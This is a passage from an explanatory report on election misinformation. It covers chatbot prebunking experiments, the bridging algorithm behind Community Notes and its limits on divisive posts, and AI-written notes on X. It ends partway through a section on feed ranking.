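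He and colleagues measured trust immediately after the conversation, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Strong opinions may also be harder to change than these averages suggest. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues found in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) that existing beliefs limited how well an automated check corrected misinformation about gun control.

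### Arguing with believers and warning people in advance

A chatbot can answer the particular reasons someone gives for a belief, which a label or article cannot do. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot talk with people who believed conspiracy theories. Linegar and colleagues describe the resulting fall in belief as sizable and durable. But according to He and colleagues, a 2026 study by Costello and others found that language models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at decreasing it. The outcome depends on what the chatbot's operator tells it to argue.

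Another approach is to correct a rumour before people hear it. Psychologists call this prebunking, or inoculation, because it presents a weakened form of a falsehood together with the facts against it. Linegar, of the California Institute of Technology, and colleagues tested it on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

GPT-4o wrote warnings about two sets of rumours, one about non-citizens voting, including the Nevada story, and the other about dead or impossibly old people on voter rolls. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a warning about one set or to AI-written material on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. About 90% received their assigned material in a chatbot conversation and the rest as an article. Everyone then read real articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to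 10.

| Outcome (0–10 scale) | Effect right away | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours in the warning | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other set of rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Between one and three weeks later, 81% of the participants returned for the follow-up. By then the effect on the rumours in the warning had shrunk by more than a third. The larger effect on the other set of rumours suggests that the warnings made people more sceptical of election rumours in general. That effect may also look larger because participants had not just read articles promoting those rumours.

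All of these effects are small compared with the gap between the parties. Before the experiment, Republicans' average belief in the rumours was about 7.0 and Democrats' was about 2.5, a difference 14 times the immediate effect of the warning. The election result also changed Republicans' confidence in the count by about one point, several times the effect of the warning.

The warnings would be cheap to use at scale, particularly because the articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. Only about 600 people received an article or its neutral equivalent, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight advantage for the chatbot. An election office in Nevada could publish such an article before a familiar rumour returns, but it would have to predict which one.

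## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot on Twitter (now X) called Birdwatch. It requires raters who usually disagree to agree on a note, which is known as bridging. Meta's *Community Notes* sets out the same requirement for Meta's version. Most of the research concerns X, because X publishes its code and ratings data.

### From a draft note to a set of ratings

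Suppose the AI-made picture of a masked man emptying ballots into an Eastmere drop box spreads on X. A contributor (a user who has joined the programme) can write a note about it, normally with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". To join, people need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a record of following the rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes*). New contributors can rate notes but can't write them until their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*).

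Until February 2022, Birdwatch chose notes by counting votes, and published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. But contributors tended to approve notes that suited their politics, so a large or very active group could get notes published that only its own side liked. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Twitter used to replace the vote count.

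### The model

The software first turns ratings into numbers: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then predicts the rating that each rater u would give each note n:

r(u,n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Global intercept | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| i_u | Rater intercept | How lenient this rater is compared with others |
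| i_n | Note intercept | How helpful raters find this note, after allowing for their leniency and viewpoints |
| f_u | Rater factor | The rater's position on a line of disagreement |
| f_n | Note factor | The note's position on the same line |

The product f_u · f_n raises the predicted rating when the rater's factor and the note's factor have the same sign, and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The model infers contributors' positions from their ratings alone; X does not ask about their politics. People who repeatedly approve and reject the same notes get similar factors. Which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

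To fit the model, the software starts with rough guesses for all these values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

Mathematicians call this matrix factorisation, because it reduces a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes to a few numbers for each rater and note. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a slightly larger version to 212.9 million ratings in about three hours on one graphics processor.

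The last two parts of the total penalise large values, a technique called regularisation. Without them, the model could fit a handful of ratings perfectly by assigning extreme values to the people and notes involved. That was a serious risk in the pilot, where the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts five times as large as the penalty on factors, so the model accounts for approval through shared viewpoint where possible and raises a note's intercept only for approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain.

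To be shown on X, a note needs an intercept (i_n) of at least 0.40, a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least five ratings. X counts only ratings from people who have rated at least ten notes. Notes that fall short usually stay labelled "needs more ratings", although some are labelled "not helpful". X now runs several variants of the model, including some for particular topics or groups of users, but each still places people on a single line.

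### Two notes with 90% approval

Suppose two contributors write notes saying that the Eastmere picture is AI-made. Note A also accuses one party of using the picture to steal the election, while Note B links to a statement from the town hall. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.5, every rater intercept 0 and every rater factor either +1 or −1, and ignore the penalties.

| | Approval in the +1 camp | Approval in the −1 camp | Overall approval |
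|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% |
| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The best fit makes each camp's predicted rating equal to its actual approval rate. For Note A, that gives two equations:

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations for Note A gives 1 + 2i_n = 1, so its intercept is 0 and its factor is 0.5. For Note B, both predictions must equal 0.9, so its intercept is 0.4 and its factor is 0. The old 84% rule would have published both notes. Under bridging, Note B just reaches the threshold and Note A falls far short.

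More generally, if p₊ and p₋ are the approval rates in the two camps, this simplified model gives

i_n = (p₊ + p₋) ÷ 2 − 0.5

The average of the two rates must therefore be at least 90%, so a note with unanimous support in one camp still needs 80% in the other. The size of each camp does not appear in the formula, so a thousand more supporters from the +1 camp would not help Note A. Real raters have factors of many sizes, so X's results fit these thresholds less exactly.

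The penalties matter most when one camp has not voted. Suppose Note C has 20 approvals from the +1 camp and no other ratings. The data then supply only one equation, i_n + f_n = 0.5. An intercept of 0.5 with a factor of 0 would fit perfectly, as would an intercept of 0 with a factor of 0.5. Because the intercept carries five times the penalty, the cheapest solution makes the factor five times as large:

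i_n ≈ 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.08

The note stays unpublished, and further approvals from the same side would barely change its score. The penalties would also lower Note B's intercept slightly, to 0.397, so it would need one more approval to appear.

### Why notes with few ratings have to wait

If one person from the −1 camp now approves Note C, its intercept rises from 0.08 to about 0.48, well above the threshold. A single vote, which might be accidental, should not have that much influence.

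Small samples can also mislead when both camps have voted. A mediocre note that 70% of raters in each camp would approve has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of approval from all of its first five raters. With 50 ratings, the chance that at least 90% approve is less than one in a thousand. The minimum of five ratings therefore excludes only the least reliable results.

Under rules that X updated in March 2025, a note that qualifies to be shown must wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings arrive. A separate statistical model predicts whether the note is likely to lose its "helpful" status, partly from how the ratings divide between the two ends of the line and whether they came in a burst. If it predicts a reversal, the wait can last up to three hours. The model can only delay a note, because the final decision still depends on the bridging score. The delay reduces the number of notes that appear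 and then vanish, but a false rumour about when the polls close can spread during a three-hour wait.

More time does not help a note if too few people are available to rate it. The median Greek note has 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. The main obstacle for Greek notes therefore seems to be a shortage of raters rather than unusual disagreement among them.

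### Early evidence that bridging works

Twitter tested its candidate models by showing users posts with or without notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes that the new kind of model had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that had passed the 84% vote, the reduction was 22%. Democrats also rated the new model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes from the older methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

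Twitter used that round to choose among models, which tends to exaggerate how well the chosen model performs. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen model's notes reduced agreement by 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for publication, so it might understate the effect of published notes. Wojcik and colleagues worked for Twitter, and they excluded some posts for ethical reasons, such as vaccine posts that used images of children. Even so, the surveys support the claim that bridging can select notes that both parties find useful.

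The rule change may also have affected the contributors. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, and a score for how neatly their relationships split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But contributors also became more negative about each other's notes, and the share of hostile relationships rose from 32% to 39%.

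One possible reason is that contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a bad note takes less work than checking the sources of a good one. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the new rule caused these changes, because the number of raters also roughly doubled between the two periods, although the positions of people active in both became less polarised too.

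Bertani and colleagues had outside evaluators judge 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The sample was drawn from everything contributors had written, published or not, so the comparison tests whether contributors wrote better notes, not whether bridging is better at choosing among them.

### Fewer notes on divisive subjects

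Because notes need agreement to be shown, few will appear on subjects where people rarely agree. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics, although they had not seen this happen in the pilot.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, tested the concern on 1.9 million notes. They estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament those users followed, and compared the estimates with the model's factors. In every country, the single line matched the main political divide. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

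They then calculated how often notes reached publication around four elections:

| Election | Election-related notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Some prominent political accounts almost never received a published note. Among posts with proposed notes, 3% of those by Elon Musk, X's owner, and less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign had one published.

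Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "under-moderates" elections. The percentages alone don't quite establish that, because some of the unpublished notes may have been rightly withheld. Contributors may write more slanted notes about a rival candidate than about a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, and the rule should hold slanted notes back. Researchers would have to check the accuracy of the unpublished notes to measure how many good ones the system withholds.

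### A second line of disagreement

People who support the same party can still disagree about whether to believe a health agency or a mainstream newspaper. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single axis can describe such disagreements. They fitted versions of the model with different numbers of axes and measured how well each predicted ratings held out from the fitting.

| Number of axes | Typical prediction error (0–1 scale) |
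|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second axis clearly improved the predictions, but adding a third made almost no difference. The strongest axis looked like ordinary left–right politics. On the other axis, notes about COVID-19 and about Ukraine lay furthest from the centre, while notes about immigration lay close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions.

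That label is the researchers' interpretation of the topics, since they had no survey data on whom the raters trusted. Part of the pattern may reflect region or language instead. But the extra axis seems to reflect something about the raters and not just the subject of the notes. When the researchers estimated raters' positions without notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, a second axis still helped predict how the same people would rate notes on those topics.

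Notes that divide raters along the trust axis are much less likely to be published. The researchers selected notes that had at least 100 ratings and divided raters least by politics, then sorted them by distance from the centre of the trust axis. X had published 71.5% of the fifth closest to the centre and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it.

It would be natural to blame the missing axis for this gap, but the researchers found that the furthest notes had low intercepts in both the one-axis and the two-axis fits. The simplified model shows why. Suppose everyone who trusts health agencies approves a note about vaccine safety, everyone who distrusts them rejects it, and each political camp contains equal numbers of both. Approval is then 50% in each political camp, so

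i_n = (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 0

A model with only a political axis gives the vaccine note the same score as a dull note that half of all raters happen to dislike. A model with two axes would show that the vaccine note has solid support among people who trust institutions, whatever their party. But the note's intercept would still be 0, so the current rule would not publish it.

X would have to decide whether such support should count. If it required agreement across both axes, it could publish even fewer notes about vaccines or wars. If it accepted agreement across either axis, it would publish more notes, including some that much of the public strongly rejects.

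The trust axis also makes the evidence from 2022 harder to interpret. Twitter switched to bridging four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. If many contributors turned to the war, a subject that does not divide them neatly by party, their ratings would have looked less polarised even under the old rule.

### Agreement is not truth

Like the formula that ranks posts in X's feed, the model has no term for accuracy, so a true note can fail because one camp dislikes it. A false note could also pass, in principle, if both camps believed it.

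A true note can fare badly, as a case from June 2026 shows. Posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a newly counted batch. An automated results feed had shown his rivals' new votes about a minute before his. County records showed that Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals, and the Trump administration's own chief prosecutor in Los Angeles called the rumour false.

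In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but none of the 60 appeared. They had plenty of ratings, so more time would probably not have helped. Raters disagreed even though anyone could look up the facts. DiResta argues that when one faction is committed to a false claim, its disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

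Defenders of bridging can point out that published notes tend to be accurate. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo cite evidence of this for some subjects, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research in which published notes largely agreed with expert fact-checkers. This is good evidence against the worry that both camps will approve falsehoods. Writers usually have to cite something that sceptical readers will accept, which favours solid sources. But it does not resolve DiResta's complaint about accurate notes that never appear.

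Another defence is that the system should be cautious. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes in order to publish fewer bad ones, because a misleading correction would hurt both readers and Twitter's reputation. Because of the same caution, the system withheld eight notes in the Pratt case whose writers argued that the false claim was true. However, some readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post has passed scrutiny, as participants did with unstamped headlines in the experiments on the implied truth effect.

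A different rule might not have saved the Pratt notes. Under the old vote count, opponents could have blocked them with just over 16% of the ratings. A simple majority rule might have let them through, but it would also have let the larger side publish whatever it liked about the smaller one. Professional fact-checkers did debunk the rumour, but many people who believed it would have distrusted the fact-checkers. In *The trust consensus paradox*, ISD, an institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that people across the political spectrum widely trust Community Notes, but that the features behind this trust also limit the system on polarising subjects.

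DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, and the evidence favors using it that way over using it as a replacement. A published note is a fairly good sign that a post is misleading, but readers can infer very little from a missing note about whether a political post is true.

### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it harder for an organised group to publish a note, because the group needs approval from people who usually disagree with it. Blocking a note is easier, since a note that loses the support of one camp may not be shown.

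Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes an apparent attempt to remove a note by organizing votes against it. The note, which corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The appeal may not have caused the change, because notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings arrive. But the investigators found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other.

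*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of the algorithm with artificial raters and notes. In these simulations, the algorithm withheld a substantial share of the helpful notes, and small coordinated groups could influence which ones appeared. How far these results apply to X depends on how closely the artificial raters resemble real ones.

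X's main defence is to fit the model twice. In the 2022 version, the first fit gave each note a provisional verdict. The software then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly, and refitted the model without them. It judged raters only on ratings made before a note had a verdict, so they could not improve their record by copying the result. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. X's *Contributor scores* presents them as protection against misuse, but they may also exclude honest people who often disagree with the consensus.

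In the basic model, all remaining raters have the same influence, however careful they are. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that this slows consensus and leaves scores open to strategic voting. They propose estimating the quality of each person's ratings and giving better raters more weight.

Each rating has equal influence, so people who rate more notes have more influence overall. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the busiest 1% of raters, about 10,700 people, supplied 23% of all ratings. Their habits help determine where the model separates the camps, even if nobody coordinates them.

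## What crowd notes achieve, and what changes when AI writes them

A published note can considerably slow the spread of a false post on X. But most false political posts never get one, and many notes appear only after most of the spread has happened. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes for people to rate, partly to produce more notes sooner. A year later, six accounts that X runs were writing more than half of the notes it published.

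### Reposts and likes after a note appears

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which contributors had proposed notes. Posts that draw enough raters to get a note published are probably spreading unusually fast, so comparing them directly with posts without one would be misleading. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each post with a published note, they combined posts without one into a comparison whose engagement had followed almost the same course until the note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the difference in engagement afterwards.

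Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%, relative to the comparison. Views fell by only about 14%, so many people still saw the post but fewer passed it on. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were much smaller, at between 11% and 12% for reposts and roughly 13% for likes. The two figures for reposts give a rough idea of how late the notes came:

46% × share of reposts still to come ≈ 11.5%

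About three quarters of the reposts had therefore already happened when the note appeared. Suppose a false post would collect 10,000 reposts without a note. A note that appears after the first 7,500 would prevent 46% of the remaining 2,500, or 1,150. If it appeared after the first 2,500 and had the same percentage effect, it would prevent 3,450 of the remaining 7,500.

A study in *Nature Communications* estimated that notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement by only 14.9%, again about a quarter as much, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). Notes had less effect on political material and on posts by prominent accounts. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no evidence that introducing notes in the United States had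 reduced engagement, because the notes appeared too late to affect the early, most viral stage.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. It found that notes that received a verdict typically took about six hours to get one. Suppose a contributor writes a note at noon on the rumour that Eastmere's polling stations close at 5 p.m. The note would typically appear at about 6 p.m., after some people who believed the rumour had already given up on voting.

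### How many false posts get a note

X publishes about a tenth of the notes that contributors propose. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes are stuck at "needs more ratings", a share that has been fairly stable for three years. But these are shares of notes, and a single false post can attract a dozen. To find out how many false posts carry a correction, researchers have to start from a list of posts that someone has already judged false.

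Shortly before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard announced that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard had identified "dozens" of X posts making such claims, 13 of which carried a note. One post falsely said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims to his 241.5 million followers, and none of those posts had a note.

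NewsGuard's figure is almost certainly a share of posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it, though NewsGuard's wording suggests a share of claims. If 13 posts make up the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard examined about 188. News reports did not state the sample size, the dates, how NewsGuard chose the posts, or whether contributors had proposed notes that X did not publish. Without that last detail, we can't tell whether nobody tried to correct these posts or whether raters disagreed about the corrections.

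Other counts have found somewhat better coverage. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading posts about that year's US elections, or 74%. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the X posts debunked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 also had a note. These results may differ because each group picked its posts differently, so they are poor evidence of a trend. In all three counts, though, around three quarters or more of the false posts had no correction.

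Notes sometimes fail to appear even when people submit them, as happened with the false rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the rumour began when a right-wing influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the vote counts were updating. Musk and other influencers spread it. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published articles that a note could cite. Volunteers and AI systems both submitted notes, but none appeared. DiResta objects that the phrase "no consensus" wrongly suggests the evidence was weak.

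### Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads

Meta's system is newer, and outsiders know much less about it. The company publishes only a page with about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that the page drew on a data feed that appeared to contain all of that day's published notes. He collected 6,519 notes between 4 October and 3 November 2026, the month before the midterms. Meta reports 240 published notes a day, so he probably obtained most of those published in that period.

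A language model classified 1,669 of the notes, about a quarter, as being about American politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications and agreed with 90% of those. That is roughly 54 political notes a day across three of the country's largest platforms at the height of a national campaign. Some corrected politicians, but many others were not fact-checks and offered opinions or context that readers did not need. Requiring approval from people with different views does not by itself ensure that a note corrects anything.

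Coverage on Instagram was much lower than on X. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked carried a note. Those without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that on a given day it adds notes to twice as many posts as its American fact-checking programme used to label, and that its system needs time to become established. Both figures can be right, because Meta's users may write many notes on subjects that professional fact-checkers would not choose. Most of the posts that fact-checkers would have labelled would then still have no note.

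Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that the company funds to review its moderation decisions, reached a similar view in 2026, advising that Community Notes was not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. In March it also recorded Meta's promise to publish data "on par" with X's, which the Board took to include the full text of notes, their ratings and their status histories. By November Meta had not published the data, and it declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis.

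Meta expanded the system further in September 2026, when it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Straits Times describes the test as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there. Meta has given no date for a switch, and its fact-checking partnerships outside the United States continue for now. If Meta ended those partnerships, evidence from Instagram suggests that many of the falsehoods fact-checkers now label would go uncorrected, although Latin American users might write notes on different posts than Americans do.

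### How an AI note writer works

On X, an AI note writer is a program that finds doubtful posts, researches them and proposes notes. Anyone can apply to run one. X's engineers describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

The program gets its posts from X's users. If several people ask for a note on the fake picture of the Eastmere drop box, X puts the picture into a small feed of posts in high demand. If only one person has asked Grok whether it is true, it goes into a much larger feed. Each feed involves a trade-off between speed and certainty:

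| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post on arrival | Share of posts with published human notes that it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

A new writer can use only the small feed, and it must first submit 50 practice notes. X's software checks that the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, a quota limits how many notes the writer may submit, based on its recent hit rate:

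hit rate = (published notes − rejected notes) ÷ all notes

If X has published 12 of a writer's 100 recent notes and raters have rejected 2, the writer has a hit rate of 10% (12 minus 2, out of 100) and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict do not count towards the rate, so writers are not penalised for choosing posts that few people saw.

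X's own program, the Community Writer, uses two versions of Grok. Each can search the web and X, and the program keeps the best draft from each. Other models then discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, repeat mistakes from recent failed notes, or cite sources that don't match the pictures in the post. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In four weeks of June 2026, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted roughly 40,000, of which X published about 3,600.

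Human raters and the bridging formula still decide which notes appear, but the quota probably affects which notes anyone writes. Notes like those on the Los Angeles rumour collect plenty of ratings without being published, so each would lower its writer's hit rate. A developer who wants a high quota therefore has a reason to avoid the false political claims that divide raters most. X's program also has filters that discard notes predicted to be unlikely to succeed. X's engineers reduce this effect by making the main filter more lenient when many users have asked for a note.

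An unpublished note can also do harm. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston to 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. The clip in fact showed a protest from that October. This could happen more often as contributors see more drafts, whether people or AI write them.

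### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares the AI's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. X labels AI notes, so raters knew which notes were written by AI.

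Centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), after the researchers adjusted for differences between raters and between notes. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was only about 0.01, and the fitted curve implies that those furthest to the right preferred the human notes. Since a note needs approval from raters on both sides, the gain on the left and in the centre helps less than its size suggests. Judging by their comments, raters found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. The advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

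Yet X published only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing may explain this. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. Where a post had notes of both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Because the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, a late note can fail even if everyone who sees it likes it.

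To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference is real but small, and both averages are far below the 0.40 a note needs to be published. The recalculated publication rates, 2.40% and 1.89%, were too close to tell apart.

R Street's results look much better for AI. Among 423,915 notes, X published 18.0% of those by AI writers and 8.9% of those by people. For political notes, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. However, AI writers and volunteers mostly choose different posts, which probably explains much of the gap. In Li and Bakker's study, X published 18.02% of the human notes, about twice the rate in R Street's data. The posts that reach AI writers therefore seem to be ones where a note is more likely to be published, whoever writes it, perhaps because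 many users have already asked for a correction.

R Street Institute also found that, among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of those by AI writers succeeded, compared with 68.5% of those by people. These rates leave out notes that stalled because raters split along political lines. If all but one of a writer's notes were accurate but stalled in disputes like those in Los Angeles, the writer would still score 100% as long as the one uncontroversial note succeeded. The measure is therefore useful for judging quality on easier subjects, but much less so for contested elections.

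AI writers did not clearly speed up the ratings either. The median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. X's own AI writer saves time before submission. When it and another writer both propose notes on a post, its surviving note comes first 60% of the time.

### Building a writer from outside

DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. It watches for requests for notes on American elections and uses several models to find evidence, write drafts and check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to raters.

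She expected the language models to be good at explaining things patiently, but giving them access to the evidence was harder. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Election officials often post explanations on Facebook or X, where people can read them for free but her program may not be able to retrieve them. It often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already made public. When a new rumour spreads about a ballot worker in a video, there may be nothing to retrieve until someone who knows what happened explains it, and those people are busy on election day.

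R Street's data suggest that this dependence is general. Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AFP and PolitiFact were among the sources AI writers cited most often. A platform that used AI-written notes as a reason to stop paying fact-checkers could weaken the reporting those notes rely on.

The other problem DiResta raised was that raters may reject a note's conclusion. The Los Angeles notes failed for this reason, and a better model cannot do much about it.

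### X's accounts and the volunteers

In September 2026 the six Community Writer accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes X published. Outsiders had known for some time that a few AI accounts dominated the system, but not that X operated them. DiResta points out that X introduced crowd notes so that it would no longer decide what counted as misinformation, and has now taken back much of that power.

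X's engineers reply that their program follows the same rules and uses the same public interface as any other, and that its code and prompts are public. But X has resources that outsiders lack, since it can search its own posts for free and pay for hundreds of thousands of drafts, while DiResta would have to buy access to the same material. About 9% of the program's notes are published, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers, so its success does not seem to come from exceptional notes. Raters can reject the notes it proposes, but a post goes uncorrected if nobody writes a note for it. This matters for posts by X's owner, although there is no evidence that the program avoids them.

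It is harder to tell whether AI is displacing volunteers. R Street Institute found no sign of it up to March 2026, with volunteers still writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But AI writers produced only 12.7% of new notes at that time, and by June the Community Writer alone produced 41%.

Miller and colleagues call AI notes "additive", and report that X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. Combining their figure with the 55% share gives a less comfortable result. For every 100 notes that X published before, it now publishes 186:

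Community Writer: 0.55 × 186 ≈ 102

Everyone else: 186 − 102 ≈ 84

Volunteers wrote all of the original 100. They now share the 84 with other AI writers, so their published notes have fallen by at least 16%. The two sources cover slightly different days, and some of the fall could have happened without AI. Readers still see many more corrections than before, but some of the added AI notes have replaced human notes that X would otherwise have published.

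Volunteers may be writing less, or they may be writing as much as before but getting less attention from raters. Among posts with a published note in June, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and did not write their own because they found it good enough. Another 30% of the posts had notes only from people, often on subjects that were fast-moving or required more nuanced knowledge, so losing those writers would leave gaps that AI does not yet fill.

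Losing raters would be worse, because no note can appear without them. The engineers argue that AI may help keep them, since people like seeing notes they rated get published. Of the ratings given to Community Writer notes, 29% go to notes that X publishes, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. Nobody has yet shown whether the higher rate keeps volunteers rating, or whether people lose interest in a crowd project when a company's software does most of the writing.

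## Ranking: raising trustworthy sources in feeds and search

Fact-checks, labels and crowd notes often appear after most of a false post's audience has seen it. Ranking happens earlier, because a feed or search engine has to order items before showing them. A platform could use that step to favour trustworthy sources, but most large feeds rank posts mainly by how likely people are to react to them.

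### How a feed orders two posts

X's "For You" feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of the probabilities of different user reactions. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones (X, 2026). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists some of the weights that Business Insider found in code X released in August.

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of an Eastmere resident's feed. One is the rumour that the polling stations close at 5 p.m., and the other is from the local newspaper and gives the correct time of 8 p.m. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are invented.

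| Action | Weight | Chance for the rumour | Chance for the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 1% |
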